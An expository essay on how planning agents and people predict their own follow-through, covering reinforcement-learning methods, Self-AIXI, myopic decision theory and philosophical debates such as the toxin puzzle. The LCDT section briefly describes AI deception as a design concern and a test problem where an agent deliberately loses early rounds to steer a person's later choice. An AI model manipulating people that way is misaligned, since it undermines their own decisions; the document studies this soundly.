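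Q-learning has correctly learned where the cliff is and how large the penalty for a fall is, and its goal stays the same from one square to the next. Its values are wrong only as a forecast of its own behaviour. They assume that every later move will be the one the program rates highest, but 7.5 per cent of the time it makes a different move. If the programmers gradually reduce the exploration rate to zero, that assumption becomes true and both methods settle on the path along the edge. A programmer who plans to switch exploration off after training therefore has good reason to want Q-learning's values.

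Sarsa does better here without being a reflective planner. It does not predict its next move, and the random moves affect its choices only because their results have gone into its averages. A variant called Expected Sarsa comes closer to reflective planning. Its target is the reward plus the average value of the possible next moves, each weighted by the probability that the program will make it. The follow-through formula does the same with q2 and q3. On the cliff task, Expected Sarsa outperforms both of the other methods. But the program gets those probabilities from the exploration rule its programmers gave it, while an agent with a self-model has to predict its choices from that model.

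### Replanning at every step

A robot that follows a stored plan can fail when something unexpected happens, so many systems revise their plans as they act. Nilsson (1973), in *Hierarchical Robot Planning and Execution System*, describes a robot control program that deliberately mixes planning and execution at various levels. In the most thorough form of replanning, the agent makes a complete plan, performs only the first step, observes the result, then discards the remaining steps and plans again.

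This agent does not have to remember its plan, because it makes a new one at each step. In the small job, it finds a three-step plan worth 14 and takes the first step. It then finds a two-step plan worth 16 and takes the first step of that. Finally, it finds a one-step plan worth 18 and takes that step, which completes the job. If a box slips out of its grip, it plans from the new position.

The agent depends on its future self even though it settles on only one step at a time, because the value of that step comes from the part of the plan it is about to discard. By itself, the first step of the small job is worth −2. It is worth 14 only if the same program, planning again one step later and two steps later, finds the same remaining steps or others just as good. Replanning lets the agent respond to surprises in the world, but it still assumes that the agent will want the same result later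 and does nothing to ensure this. A replanning agent is therefore more vulnerable than PLANEX1 to a change of goal. If its goal changes after the first step, it will make a good plan for the new goal and the first step will be wasted, whereas an executor that simply ran the stored sequence would have finished the job.

An agent can also waste steps when its goal has not changed. Suppose the farmer needs only one well, could dig it in either of two places, and values each job at 14. She takes the first step at the eastern site, which makes finishing there worth 16, while the western site is still worth 14. She ought to carry on in the east. But if her estimates vary by more than 2 from day to day, she may rate the western site higher the next morning and start digging there. Now she has a shaft in each place, and finishing either is worth 16, so she has no reason to prefer one. She could guard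 against this by changing sites only when the new plan looks better by a clear margin, say 4. To do that, she would have to remember the old plan and give it some weight because she had already adopted it, which is the idea behind architectures that store intentions.

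## Planners that predict their own later choices

An agent that replans at every step assumes it will keep choosing well. A reflective planner forecasts its later choices, so it may reject a good plan because it expects to abandon it.

An agent can have a self-model, the part of its model of the world that predicts what it will do, without being a reflective planner. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes an agent that learns to predict its own actions but ignores those predictions when it plans. It searches for the best course of action as if it could decide every step.

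Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives a reason for a planner to take predictions of its own actions into account. Suppose a robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. If the robot plans its future actions without predicting them, it will keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Q-learning makes a similar mistake in the cliff example. A robot that predicts its own actions can learn from its record that it does badly in those rooms, and stay out of them.

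### Replacing the search with a self-model

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes the clearest formal case, an agent called Self-AIXI. It is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in. It then searches through all its possible future actions for the best course. Self-AIXI learns about its environment in the same way, but it predicts its own future actions instead of searching through them.

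Let h be the history so far, meaning everything the agent has done and observed. Self-AIXI values an action a by two formulas, each of which uses the other:

Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) [ r + γ v(h, a, e) ]

v(h) = Σ ζ(a | h) Q(h, a)

It then takes the action with the highest Q(h, a). In the first formula, e is what the agent observes next, including a reward r, and the sum runs over everything it might observe. The environment model ξ (xi) gives the probability of each observation, γ is the discount factor, and v is the value of the resulting history. In the second formula, the self-model ζ (zeta) gives the probability that the agent will take each action after history h, and v(h) is the average value of those actions, weighted by their probabilities. Catt and colleagues also rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1, which doesn't change the agent's choice.

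AIXI takes a maximum over its actions at every step of its plan, as in the Bellman equation. Self-AIXI takes a maximum only over the action it is choosing now, and averages over its later actions according to how likely it predicts each one to be. It has to learn these probabilities, whereas Expected Sarsa already knows them.

The agent learns to predict its own actions by keeping a list of policies it might be following, each with a weight. The forecast ζ is the weighted average of the probabilities these policies give to each action. After each action, the agent multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave to the action, then divides by the probability ζ gave to it. Policies that gave the action a higher probability than ζ did therefore gain weight.

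In the small job from earlier, the three steps are worth −2 each and the result is worth 20, with no discounting. The agent considers two policies equally likely. Under the first, it always continues after starting, and under the second, it continues half the time. The chance of taking the second step is then 0.75. If the agent takes it, the weight on the first policy rises from 0.5 to 0.67, which makes the chance of taking the third step 0.83. Starting is worth −2 + 0.75(−2 + 0.83 × 18), or about 7.75, so the agent starts. At the second and third steps, it compares continuing with stopping, finds that continuing is worth more, and continues.

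The agent was certain to finish, but it gave itself only about a 63 per cent chance because its forecast averages over its candidate policies, whereas at each step it takes whichever action looks best. The self-model then learns from what the agent did. At the outset of a second job of the same kind, the agent estimates the job's value at 11.5, and for a third it estimates about 13.3. These estimates approach the 14 that a planner built to follow through would have assumed from the start.

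Catt and colleagues had a practical reason to study self-prediction. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero train a network to predict the moves their own search will choose, so that they don't have to repeat the full search on the next move. Self-AIXI leaves out the search entirely. Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI in five environments, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in the other two.

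### Starting as evidence of finishing

Before it acts, an agent may not know whether it is the sort that starts jobs. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.1 to being a finisher, 0.1 to being a dabbler who stops after the first step, and 0.8 to being an idler who never takes a step. If it uses these probabilities to value the small job, it calculates a 10 per cent chance of finishing, and starting is worth −0.4. But an idler would not start, so the agent can rule out being one when it considers the case where it starts. Finishing and dabbling are then equally likely, and starting is worth 6.

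The second calculation is the right one, because a follow-through probability assumes that the agent has taken the earlier steps. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out that one equation in the original paper uses the weights from before the action. They think this was probably a slip, since it conflicts with the rest of the paper, and their own definition updates on the action first. The choice matters to decision theorists because causal decision theory counts only what an action causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what the action is evidence of. Starting the job is evidence that the agent was never an idler, even though it doesn't cause an idler to become a finisher.

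*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this to the agent's surroundings. Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself and its environment separate, so it learns only about itself from its own actions. The embedded agents use a single model for both, so an agent playing a game against an exact copy of itself can treat its own move as evidence of what the copy will do. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector would get 3, but the agent expects the copy to match its move, so it cooperates.

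For an agent planning alone, separating the beliefs may not matter much. Wyeth shows that if the hypotheses are rich enough, the separate and joint beliefs differ by at most a constant factor, so either kind of agent can approximately learn what the other assumes.

### An agent that holds its later choices fixed

By contrast, an agent using Shimi and Hubinger's LCDT, or "lonely" causal decision theory, assumes that its present choice cannot affect any other decision. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* specifies that this includes the agent's own future decisions. The agent draws a diagram of causes and effects, as any causal decision theorist would, but before choosing it cuts the links from its present choice to those other decisions. It then assigns each option in those decisions a probability that stays the same whatever it does now. Shimi and Hubinger aimed to design an AI that would not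 deceive people, since deceiving someone usually means trying to change what they will decide.

An agent like this can still carry out some plans with more than one step. Suppose digging a shaft costs 2, a pump costs 2, and a well with a pump is worth 20. Let p be the fixed chance that the agent will buy a pump. If it digs, it expects −2 + 18p. If it doesn't dig, it expects −2p, because it thinks it is just as likely to buy a pump without a shaft. Digging is better by 20p − 2, so the agent digs whenever p is above 0.1. It can take into account the shaft's direct effect on the pump's value, even though it ignores any effect of the shaft on its decision to buy a pump.

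Much then depends on where p comes from. Shimi and Hubinger say it is not clear how to compute an agent's prior over its own decisions. This makes no difference in the problems they study, but it would in the farmer's case. Suppose she digs a well one year in twenty, always fits a pump when she does, and never buys one otherwise. Her chance of buying a pump in any given year is then 0.05. An LCDT agent that used this figure would refuse to dig, even though it would certainly fit a pump if it dug.

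LCDT assigns no value to a first step that is useful only because it changes a later decision. In the example of the doctor's painful test, suppose the patient has one of two equally likely diseases. The right treatment is worth 20, the wrong one is worth nothing, and the pain of the test counts as a loss of 3. The test shows which disease the patient has, so testing and then treating accordingly is worth 17, compared with 10 for guessing. But an LCDT doctor assumes that the test cannot affect her choice of treatment. She expects to be right half the time either way, so she sees the test as a loss of 3. For the same reason, she would never set herself a reminder or make a promise to strengthen her resolve. Shimi and Hubinger point out that an LCDT agent could not even ask a person to open a door for it.

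The doctor may know that she would use the test result. LCDT makes its cuts only when the agent is deciding, so the agent can keep an accurate model of how its actions influence later ones, but it cannot use that part of the model when choosing.

A variant called LCDT[N] lets the agent trace its influence through N later decisions before making the cuts. With N set to 1, the doctor could order the test, but some of the behaviour LCDT was meant to prevent would return. In one of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems, an agent gets a reward each time it matches a person's choice. If it gets all the early rounds wrong, the person will copy its choice in the last round, and the rewards are set so that this strategy earns more overall. LCDT matches the person in every round where it can. Even LCDT[1] fails the early rounds on purpose.

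### What the convergence proof needs

Self-AIXI may start with a badly wrong forecast, but Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap between its expected performance and AIXI's shrinks to zero as it gains experience.

The proof starts from the fact that the self-model learns to predict the agent's actions as long as the agent's real policy is on its list. Once the predictions are accurate, choosing the best current action gains almost nothing over taking the predicted one. Catt and colleagues then show that if no single change of action would improve a policy much, the policy is close to the best one. If the average gain from a single change is less than β, the policy falls short of the best by less than β / (1 − γ(1 + α)), where α limits how badly the agent would behave after an action it does not normally take. If γ is 0.9 and α is zero, the bound is 10β.

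A list that includes the agent's own policy is hard to make because the agent works out its policy from the whole list, so the policy tends to be more complex than anything on it. Contradictions are also possible, since a program could predict its own next action and then do the opposite. Catt and colleagues assume that a suitable list exists. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Wyeth and colleagues also show that a program can approximate such an oracle ever more closely, though it cannot compute how close the approximation is.

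The limit on α is a more serious problem. The agent's shortfall is the gap between the best it could do from now on and what it would get by acting as its self-model predicts. The proof assumes that the average shortfall after any next action, even the worst, is at most 1 + α times the average shortfall after the agent's usual action, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. If γ is 0.9, the average shortfall can be at most about 11 per cent larger. Catt and colleagues call a policy that meets this condition "sensible off-policy". They conjectured that Self-AIXI would meet it except in some exotic cases.

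Wyeth objects that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion, and gives an example called "Sink or swim". An agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim. But if reaching the other island is worth 10 and drowning costs 1,000, the agent will jump only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that it will choose to swim. If it is 98 per cent sure, it stays where it is and never finds out that it would have swum.

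*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproved the conjecture with a choice between "up" and "down". In the simplest version, going up earns a reward of, say, 0.85 each round until the agent first goes down, and nothing after that. The first down also earns nothing, but each later down in an unbroken run earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, always going up is worth 8.5 and always going down is worth 9. Suppose the agent expects to go up in every later round, whatever it does now. Going down then looks worth 0, so it goes up, and its forecast comes true. On this path it falls 0.5 short of the best plan, but after a single down the shortfall would be 10.

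More experience doesn't help, because the agent is wrong about what it would do after going down, and it never goes down. In the proof, the agent starts with a bias strong enough to keep it going up forever, even though its hypotheses include the true one.

An agent could avoid some of these traps by planning a few moves ahead before relying on its self-model. The same paper defines a k-step planner, which searches for its next k actions and uses the forecast only for what comes after them. Self-AIXI is a one-step planner. In the small job, a three-step planner would give starting a value of 14, however little it trusted itself to finish, because the job would end before the planner used the forecast. But for any fixed k, some environments still trap the planner. In the up/down example, an agent that always expected to go back to up would have to plan 29 moves ahead before going down looked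 better. The paper proves that the planners settle on near-best responses to their own beliefs if k grows without limit and their calculation errors shrink to zero.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes random exploration instead. The agent usually takes the action it rates highest, but with a small fixed probability it picks one at random. The paper proves, without the disputed assumptions, that this change eventually brings Self-AIXI's performance close to the best possible. In the up/down example, after one accidental down, up gives a reward of 0 and another down gives a reward of 1, so the agent goes down again and its self-model starts to learn that it does. On the islands, exploration would sometimes make the agent jump, but might also make it sink.

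Wyeth hoped to show that an agent that is nearly certain of its own policy will act almost optimally. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. The agent in the up/down example makes this mistake, although it correctly predicts everything it will do.

### Distrust between selves with one goal

An agent can get stuck in this way even if it knows the exact reward for every option. Suppose it chooses 0, 1 or 2 units of reward each day and has a discount factor of 0.9. Choosing 2 every day would be worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. But the agent always believes that if it chooses anything other than 1, it will choose 0 every day after that. Choosing 1 every day is worth 10, while it values taking 2 today at only 2 because it expects to choose 0 from then on. It therefore chooses 1 every day and gets half the reward it could have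 had.

A runner might train every day, however tired she is, because she is convinced that she would quit for good if she took one day off. She would run better with rest days. She has never tested what she would do after a day off, although her streak seems to confirm that her rule works.

The agent's selves are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none can gain by changing its own choice, given what it expects the others to do. They all want as much discounted reward as possible, and each correctly predicts that the next will choose 1. They are mistaken only about what would happen if one of them chose differently.

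Suppose the agent takes 2 one day, expecting to choose 0 from then on. The next morning, it expects to choose 0 on every later day, whatever it does now. It therefore has nothing to lose by taking 2 again, so it does, and its earlier prediction turns out to be mistaken.

Game theorists have a general test for this, the one-shot deviation principle. It applies to any rule that says what to choose after every possible history, including histories the rule itself would never lead to. The rule passes if, after every history, the agent could not do better by departing from it once and then following it again. If rewards have an upper and a lower limit and every self maximises the same discounted total, a rule that passes is the best rule overall.

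In the example, the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a rule passes the test, and let V(h) be what it is worth after history h. Taking 2 today and then returning to the rule cannot be an improvement, so V(h) is at least 2 + 0.9 × V(h, 2), where (h, 2) is the history with today's 2 added. Since 20 = 2 + 0.9 × 20, it follows that

20 − V(h) ≤ 0.9 × [20 − V(h, 2)].

The shortfall today is therefore at most 0.9 times the shortfall tomorrow, which is at most 0.9 times the shortfall the day after, and so on. No shortfall can be more than 20, so today's is at most 20 × 0.9ⁿ for every number of days n. It must therefore be zero. The only rule that passes is to take 2 every day, whatever has happened before.

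The final stage of Catt and colleagues' proof resembles this principle, but it tests for single improvements only along the histories that the agent's own policy tends to produce, so the proof needs a further assumption about other histories. The agent that keeps to 1 passes the test on every day it lives through but would fail it after a first departure from 1.

Threats can be more durable between people with different goals. A shopkeeper who refuses to serve a thief may gain by sticking to the refusal. But when the selves share one goal, carrying out a threat to choose 0 hurts both the self that does it and all the earlier selves.

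An agent that understood this could reason its way out, but a little foresight might not be enough. The table shows the value of taking 2 today if the agent can foresee taking 2 for a given number of days, including today, and still expects 0 after that.

| Days of taking 2 that the agent foresees | Value of taking 2 today |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 9.4 |
| 7 | 10.4 |
| All | 20 |

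Keeping to 1 is worth 10, so the agent departs from it only if it can see at least seven days ahead, which requires a k of at least 7. With a known last day, backward induction would remove the distrust entirely. The agent would take 2 on the last day whatever had happened before, so it would have no reason to hold back on the day before, and so on back to the present.

Self-distrust is sometimes justified. The robot in the radioactive rooms does misbehave, because its actions there don't follow from its own choices. If taking 2 damaged the agent so that it could only choose 0 from then on, always choosing 1 would be the best policy. A person who expects to give in to temptation may also be right, since her later self may no longer want what she wants now. To tell whether an agent's distrust is justified, an observer would need to know what the agent would do after taking 2, and watching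 it choose 1 every day doesn't show that.

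## Whether follow-through is predicted or decided

Self-AIXI predicts its own later choices from its record, much as it predicts everything else. When a person does this, it can seem like a mistake, because what she does later is up to her. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, imagines a friend who has come into a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. The friend agrees that it would be better to save the money or repair his house, but he insists that he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. White thinks the friend is failing to take responsibility for himself, because he is speculating about something he should be deciding.

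But people who refuse to make such predictions plan badly. White's other main example is someone who would like to call her mother on Mother's Day but usually ends up saying something cruel on the phone. She is able to call and be kind, which would be best, but given how these calls usually go, she should probably send an email. A farmer who has abandoned every well she began is in a similar position. She can finish the next one if she chooses to, but if she ignores her record, she could easily end up paying for another unfinished well.

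### The argument from betting

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that someone deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to the available options. Levi's slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction". White supports this with the case of someone lying in bed who thinks she will probably decide to stay there. Her prediction can't sensibly count as a reason to stay or to get up. If it persuaded her to get up, staying in bed would no longer be likely, and she would have lost her reason for getting up.

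Spohn's argument starts from the usual way of measuring probabilities, by the bets a person would accept. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is two thirds should pay up to 10 for a ticket that pays 15 if it rains, and up to 4 for a ticket that pays 6. Only the ratio of price to prize matters. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, uses the same figures to show that bets on one's own actions work differently. Suppose resting today is worth 4 more to the farmer than digging. If a ticket costs 10 and pays 15 if she digs, she gains 5 by buying it and digging, which is more than the 4 she gives up by not resting, so she does both. If the ticket costs 4 and pays 6, she would gain only 2, so she turns it down and rests. She accepts one bet and rejects the other although the ratio is the same, so her bets don't reveal any probability of her digging.

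Rabinowicz objects that the farmer can buy the ticket without deciding to dig. If she might rest after buying it, she could lose 10, so she may refuse a ticket that would be profitable if she dug. The argument works only if she is certain she will do whatever is best, which is already a prediction about her own choice.

Levi (2007) argues differently in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Suppose the farmer prefers digging to resting, and somebody offers her a ticket that pays 10 if she digs. She can safely pay anything up to 10, because she can buy the ticket and then dig. If the price she would pay measures her probability, she must be certain that she will dig. Levi also holds that nobody can treat something as an option while certain of not doing it. Resting would then stop being an option, as would the inferior alternatives in every other decision, and principles of rational choice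 would have nothing to rule out. To avoid this, Levi denies that she should have a probability for digging, or at least that she should use one to work out what her options are worth.

Rabinowicz replies with the example of a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist is willing to swerve into another lane and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. In the same way, the farmer may be willing to buy the ticket and dig without being willing to buy it whether or not she digs. Levi answers that if buying and digging together is really one of her options, she can count on doing both once she chooses it. This may be true when both acts happen at once, but it would not be true of a plan, because choosing on Monday to dig and then line the shaft doesn't ensure that she lines it on Friday.

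Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues against the thesis more broadly. A diner who hasn't yet chosen her wine can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a shot of petrol. Hájek also rejects Levi's step from rationality to certainty. A rational person may doubt that she will choose rationally, and even if she is sure she will, she may need time to work out which option is best. Until then, the other options remain possible as far as she knows. He adds that, under the thesis, someone who thought last week that she had an even chance of ordering red wine would stop assigning it any probability when she began to deliberate and assign it one again when she finished, without having learned anything that justified either change.

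One of Hájek's replies draws on the decision theorist James Joyce. Onlookers have to rely on the farmer's past behaviour, but she also knows which way she is leaning. Making up her mind produces new evidence that overrides her record. Joyce concludes that a rational agent may, while deliberating, set aside evidence about what she is likely to choose. This explains what is wrong with the gambler's attitude at the betting window without denying that he can have a probability for betting. According to *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, the remaining disagreement between Joyce and Levi is partly verbal, because it depends on whether an intention counts as a belief.

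### Choices still to come

A planner mostly needs to predict choices that she is not making yet. In a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Levi thinks an agent may predict her own future choices just as she predicts other people's. Lining the shaft on Friday is not one of the farmer's options on Monday, so on Monday she can assign it a probability. White makes the same point about the Mother's Day call, where what the daughter will say on the phone is a different question from whether to pick it up.

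Present and future choices are harder to separate when one depends on the other. Suppose the farmer thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of having a new well by the end of the month, based on a 50 per cent chance if she starts today and zero if she doesn't. Then her chance of starting today must be 0.2 / 0.5, or 40 per cent. If she can't have a probability for starting, she can't have the 20 per cent either. Hájek counts such consequences against the thesis. He imagines choosing between pizza and Chinese food one Tuesday and expecting to make the same choice the next Tuesday. If he has no probability for choosing pizza tonight, he can't have one for choosing it next week.

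The farmer can still use the 50 per cent figure, because it is her chance of finishing *given* that she starts. Rabinowicz argues that an agent can have a probability conditional on an action without having a probability for the action itself, and Hájek agrees that conditional probabilities can exist without the unconditional ones. Follow-through probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps, so even someone who accepts Levi's thesis can use them.

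The probabilities a planner assigns to her own future actions are still awkward to measure by betting. If the farmer bets on Monday that she will line the shaft on Friday, she gives herself a new reason to line it. To avoid this, Rabinowicz imagines a bet that she forgets as soon as she has made it. The most she would pay for that bet would show how likely she thought she was to do the work. This method doesn't work for an action she is choosing now, because she has no time to forget the bet before she chooses.

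Levi also concludes that a series of choices is not equivalent to a single choice among complete strategies made at the outset, though decision theorists often treat the two as equivalent. The farmer can choose on Monday to dig, but she cannot yet make her later choices. If Levi is right, she can choose only the first step now, and Pollock's idea of choosing all the steps as a package describes what she hopes to do.

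### Intending as a kind of believing

In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, Hieronymi (2026) compares predicting that one will lose a match with deciding to throw it. In both cases one expects to lose, but someone making the prediction considers whether they *will* lose, using evidence such as the opponent's skill, while someone making the decision considers whether *to* lose, based on whatever seems to count in favour of losing, such as a bribe.

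The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing "without observation". A man with a shopping list knows what he is buying without watching his own hands. In her example, a detective follows him round the shop and lists everything he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the man bought margarine, the detective should correct the record, whereas the man's mistake is in what he bought. An intention is like the shopping list, since the person who has it should change what she does to fit it.

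David Velleman goes further and identifies an intention with a belief about what one will do. Ferrero (2008), in *What good is a diachronic will?*, explains how such a belief could affect behaviour. According to Velleman, people have a standing desire to know and understand themselves. If the farmer believes she will line the shaft on Friday, she can satisfy that desire only by lining it, so the belief gives her an extra motive. The motive need not be strong, because Velleman thinks it usually just settles the choice between things she already has enough reason to do.

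The best-known counterexample comes from Michael Bratman, who developed a rival account of intentions as parts of plans. A cyclist intends to stop at the library on his way home, but he knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to go on automatic pilot and ride straight past. If he thought about it, he would believe neither that he was going to stop nor that he wasn't. He still seems to intend to stop, because he has decided to do it, may pack the books he wants to return, and has no plan to do anything else.

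A defender of the belief theory could say that the cyclist has only a conditional intention, to stop if he remembers, or that he has a partial intention to match his partial belief. The first reply seems forced, since a note on the handlebars would help him do what he already intends, and he would have no use for it if he were content to stop only if he remembered. The second gives up the simple claim that intending to act involves believing that one will. Bratman's weaker requirement is that a rational person's plans be consistent with her beliefs. She should not intend to do something she believes she won't do, but she can intend to do something while leaving open whether she will succeed.

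### Resolving against the odds

Philosophers disagree more about whether to predict giving up than about whether to predict forgetting, because giving up is a choice, while forgetting happens to the cyclist. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* discusses an example from Berislav Marušić, who wrote a book on promising and resolving against the evidence. Someone unathletic is thinking of running a marathon, which will take months of training. She has kept about 30 per cent of her past resolutions to exercise. If she believes she will keep this one, she seems to be ignoring the evidence, but if she doesn't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run.

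Vavova compares this with a version in which the runner always keeps her resolutions but has a 30 per cent chance of winning the place she needs in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. But the runner can't decide to win the lottery, whereas it seems she can decide to keep up her training. Marušić thinks she should therefore settle whether she will train by considering her reasons for training. If she relies on her record instead, she is guilty of what he calls "epistemic evasion", because she treats a matter that is up to her as if it were not.

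White denies that she has to be making that mistake. A daughter who predicts that she will be cruel on the phone believes that no decision she makes now will settle what she says later, but she can still accept that she will choose her words and be to blame for them. Marušić also worries that a planner who relies on her record will weigh her reasons only by how well they predict her behaviour. White answers with a man who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. If he goes in, he will probably leave without confessing, but confessing may matter so much that he should go in anyway. His record lowers the chance that he will confess, but it doesn't affect how important confessing is.

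Vavova takes a position between Marušić and Hájek, arguing that deliberation *complicates* prediction. A long-time smoker should use the statistics as information about how hard quitting is, because if she ignores them she may try to quit without support during a stressful month, and fail. Vavova suggests two ways to express the complication in probabilities. The runner might believe that the objective chance is 30 per cent but be more confident than that, because statistics don't bind free agents the way a lottery does. Or she might keep 30 per cent as her estimate but hold it less firmly.

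One difficulty with the suggestion that she should be more confident is that the 30 per cent records how often she has kept her *resolutions*, so it already includes whatever resolving contributes. She was equally free on the earlier occasions and usually gave up. She needs some relevant difference to expect better this time, such as a training partner or a stronger reason to run. Holding the estimate less firmly is easier to defend, since a handful of past resolutions is weak evidence about a new one.

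Hieronymi approaches the puzzle through what she calls happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. Suppose your best friend assures you that you will decide to adopt a child, and you trust her judgment. You are confident that you will, but you haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons as clearly as she thinks you will. As you come to see them, you can make the decision while still believing her prediction. Confidence in your resolve can even be a reason to start. A person may decide to become a whistleblower partly because she is certain that she won't back down, much as the farmer may start digging because she knows she finishes what she begins.

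These cases show that whether an outcome is certain is separate from whether a person controls it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness and be unable to change it, so the outcome is uncertain but not up to her. It may also be certain that someone will take a job, even though that depends entirely on her decision. If that is right, the gambler's problem is the conflict between what he predicts he will do and what he thinks he ought to do, not the prediction itself. Hieronymi regards this sort of disunity as ordinary weakness of will and thinks the sensible response is often to plan around it.

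### When a prediction can justify second best

Planning around a weakness can become a way of excusing it. White gives the example of Pierre, whose friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he reveals it now, while it will make him popular with the people he is talking to. A simple calculation of expected value supports him, because waiting would almost certainly only delay the betrayal and lose him the popularity.

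White thinks Pierre's prediction gives him no such licence, and proposes an "anti-opportunism constraint". An agent who expects to abandon the best course of action may choose a second-best course to avoid a failed attempt, but only if there are good enough reasons for it that do not also count against completing the best one. Sending an email meets this condition because it spares the mother's feelings, which a kind phone call would also do. Popularity is not such a reason for Pierre, because he could gain it only by giving up the loyalty that the best course requires.

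The rule permits some planned lapses. In a variant of the case, Pierre expects to blurt out the secret later if he keeps it now, and by then it would do his friend much more harm. White thinks Pierre may tell it now to someone who will do little damage with it, because protecting his friend's reputation is also a reason to keep quiet altogether. Hieronymi agrees with White about both versions of the case but words the rule slightly differently. She says that when a person reasons about what is second best, she should use only the reasons she would want to act on if she could count on herself.

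White is less sure what to say about Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes because it would save her 10 dollars if she relapsed. Saving money is consistent with giving up for good, so her reasoning passes the test. But throwing the packet away would make a relapse less likely, and including this effect in the calculation might be enough to show that she should do so. White is inclined to add that she should in any case care more about supporting her effort to quit than about making failure cheaper.

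### The toxin puzzle

If follow-through were simply a matter of deciding, a person could give herself any intention that would benefit her. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, tests this with an offer from an eccentric billionaire. He shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind.

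You can't win the million by planning to form the intention, collect the money and leave the toxin alone, because if that is still your plan at midnight, you don't intend to drink it. A million dollars would be worth a day's illness, but that doesn't give you a reason to drink. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will change nothing except your health. You also can't form the intention now while planning to drop it after midnight, because somebody who plans to drop an intention doesn't yet have it.

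You could get around the problem by giving yourself a separate reason to drink, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't. Kavka's contract forbids this, along with hypnosis and arranging to forget the relevant facts, so you have to form the intention without altering your mind or what you know.

A farmer digging a well gets the reward at the end, so the farmer's later self has good reason to carry on. In Kavka's case, the reward comes before the last step, which has only drawbacks. The billionaire pays for the *intention* to go on, so anyone who foresees stopping gets nothing. If he paid for a first step instead, you could take it, collect the money and stop.

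Kavka draws two conclusions. The first is that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting. If it were an inner command, you could easily give yourself that command at midnight, but you have no reason to drink the toxin. The second is that you can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but it doesn't help you form that intention, just as a bribe wouldn't help you believe that the earth is flat.

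A belief theorist can easily explain the toxin puzzle, because you can't believe you will drink the toxin while you foresee having no reason to. But the puzzle doesn't prove the belief theory, since Kavka explains it by the missing reason alone. The cyclist doubts that he will stop at the library, yet he can intend to, because he has a reason to stop and will still have it when he gets there. The marathon runner will also still have her reasons on the mornings when she is tempted to stay in bed. The toxin case shows that it is hard to intend something you see no reason to do, but it leaves open whether you can intend something you may fail to do.

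Some philosophers think that drinking the toxin could be rational. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises two responses, by David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, that depend on how rationally forming an intention is connected with rationally acting on it. If an agent could rationally stick to a plan because she had adopted it, she might be able to earn the million. The intention itself would have to give her some reason to drink when the time came.

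### The effect on the follow-through probability

The formula for starting a plan has no q1, which fits Levi's thesis. The farmer's chance of lining the shaft, q2, remains a forecast until Friday, when she decides whether to line it. If Hájek and Rabinowicz are right, she may also have a q1, but she wouldn't use it to calculate what starting is worth.

On Velleman's view, the probability that someone will follow through can depend partly on whether she expects to. Suppose someone facing the small job has a 0.8 chance of continuing at each stage if she expects to continue, but only 0.2 if she doesn't. Either forecast is then accurate once she makes it. Starting is worth about 7.9 if she forecasts 0.8 and −1.7 if she forecasts 0.2, and she can't tell from her record which forecast to adopt. She can decide to carry on without facing Kavka's difficulty, because she will have good reason to carry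 on when the time comes.

If Bratman is right about the cyclist, a person can have decided what to do and still have a follow-through probability well below 1. Suppose the cyclist always stops if he remembers, and remembers 60 per cent of the time. His q is then 0.6, however firm his intention, and he can raise it by leaving himself a note.

Marušić would have the planner treat a poor record as a sign of how hard the later steps are. She might raise her estimate of each step's cost from 2 to 3, resolve to finish, and then count on finishing because she has resolved to. Starting would then seem worth 12. But if her real chance of continuing is still 0.3 at each stage, she will lose about 1.4 per job on average. Treating the record this way helps her if it leads her to prepare better, but she still needs to estimate how much the preparation has helped.

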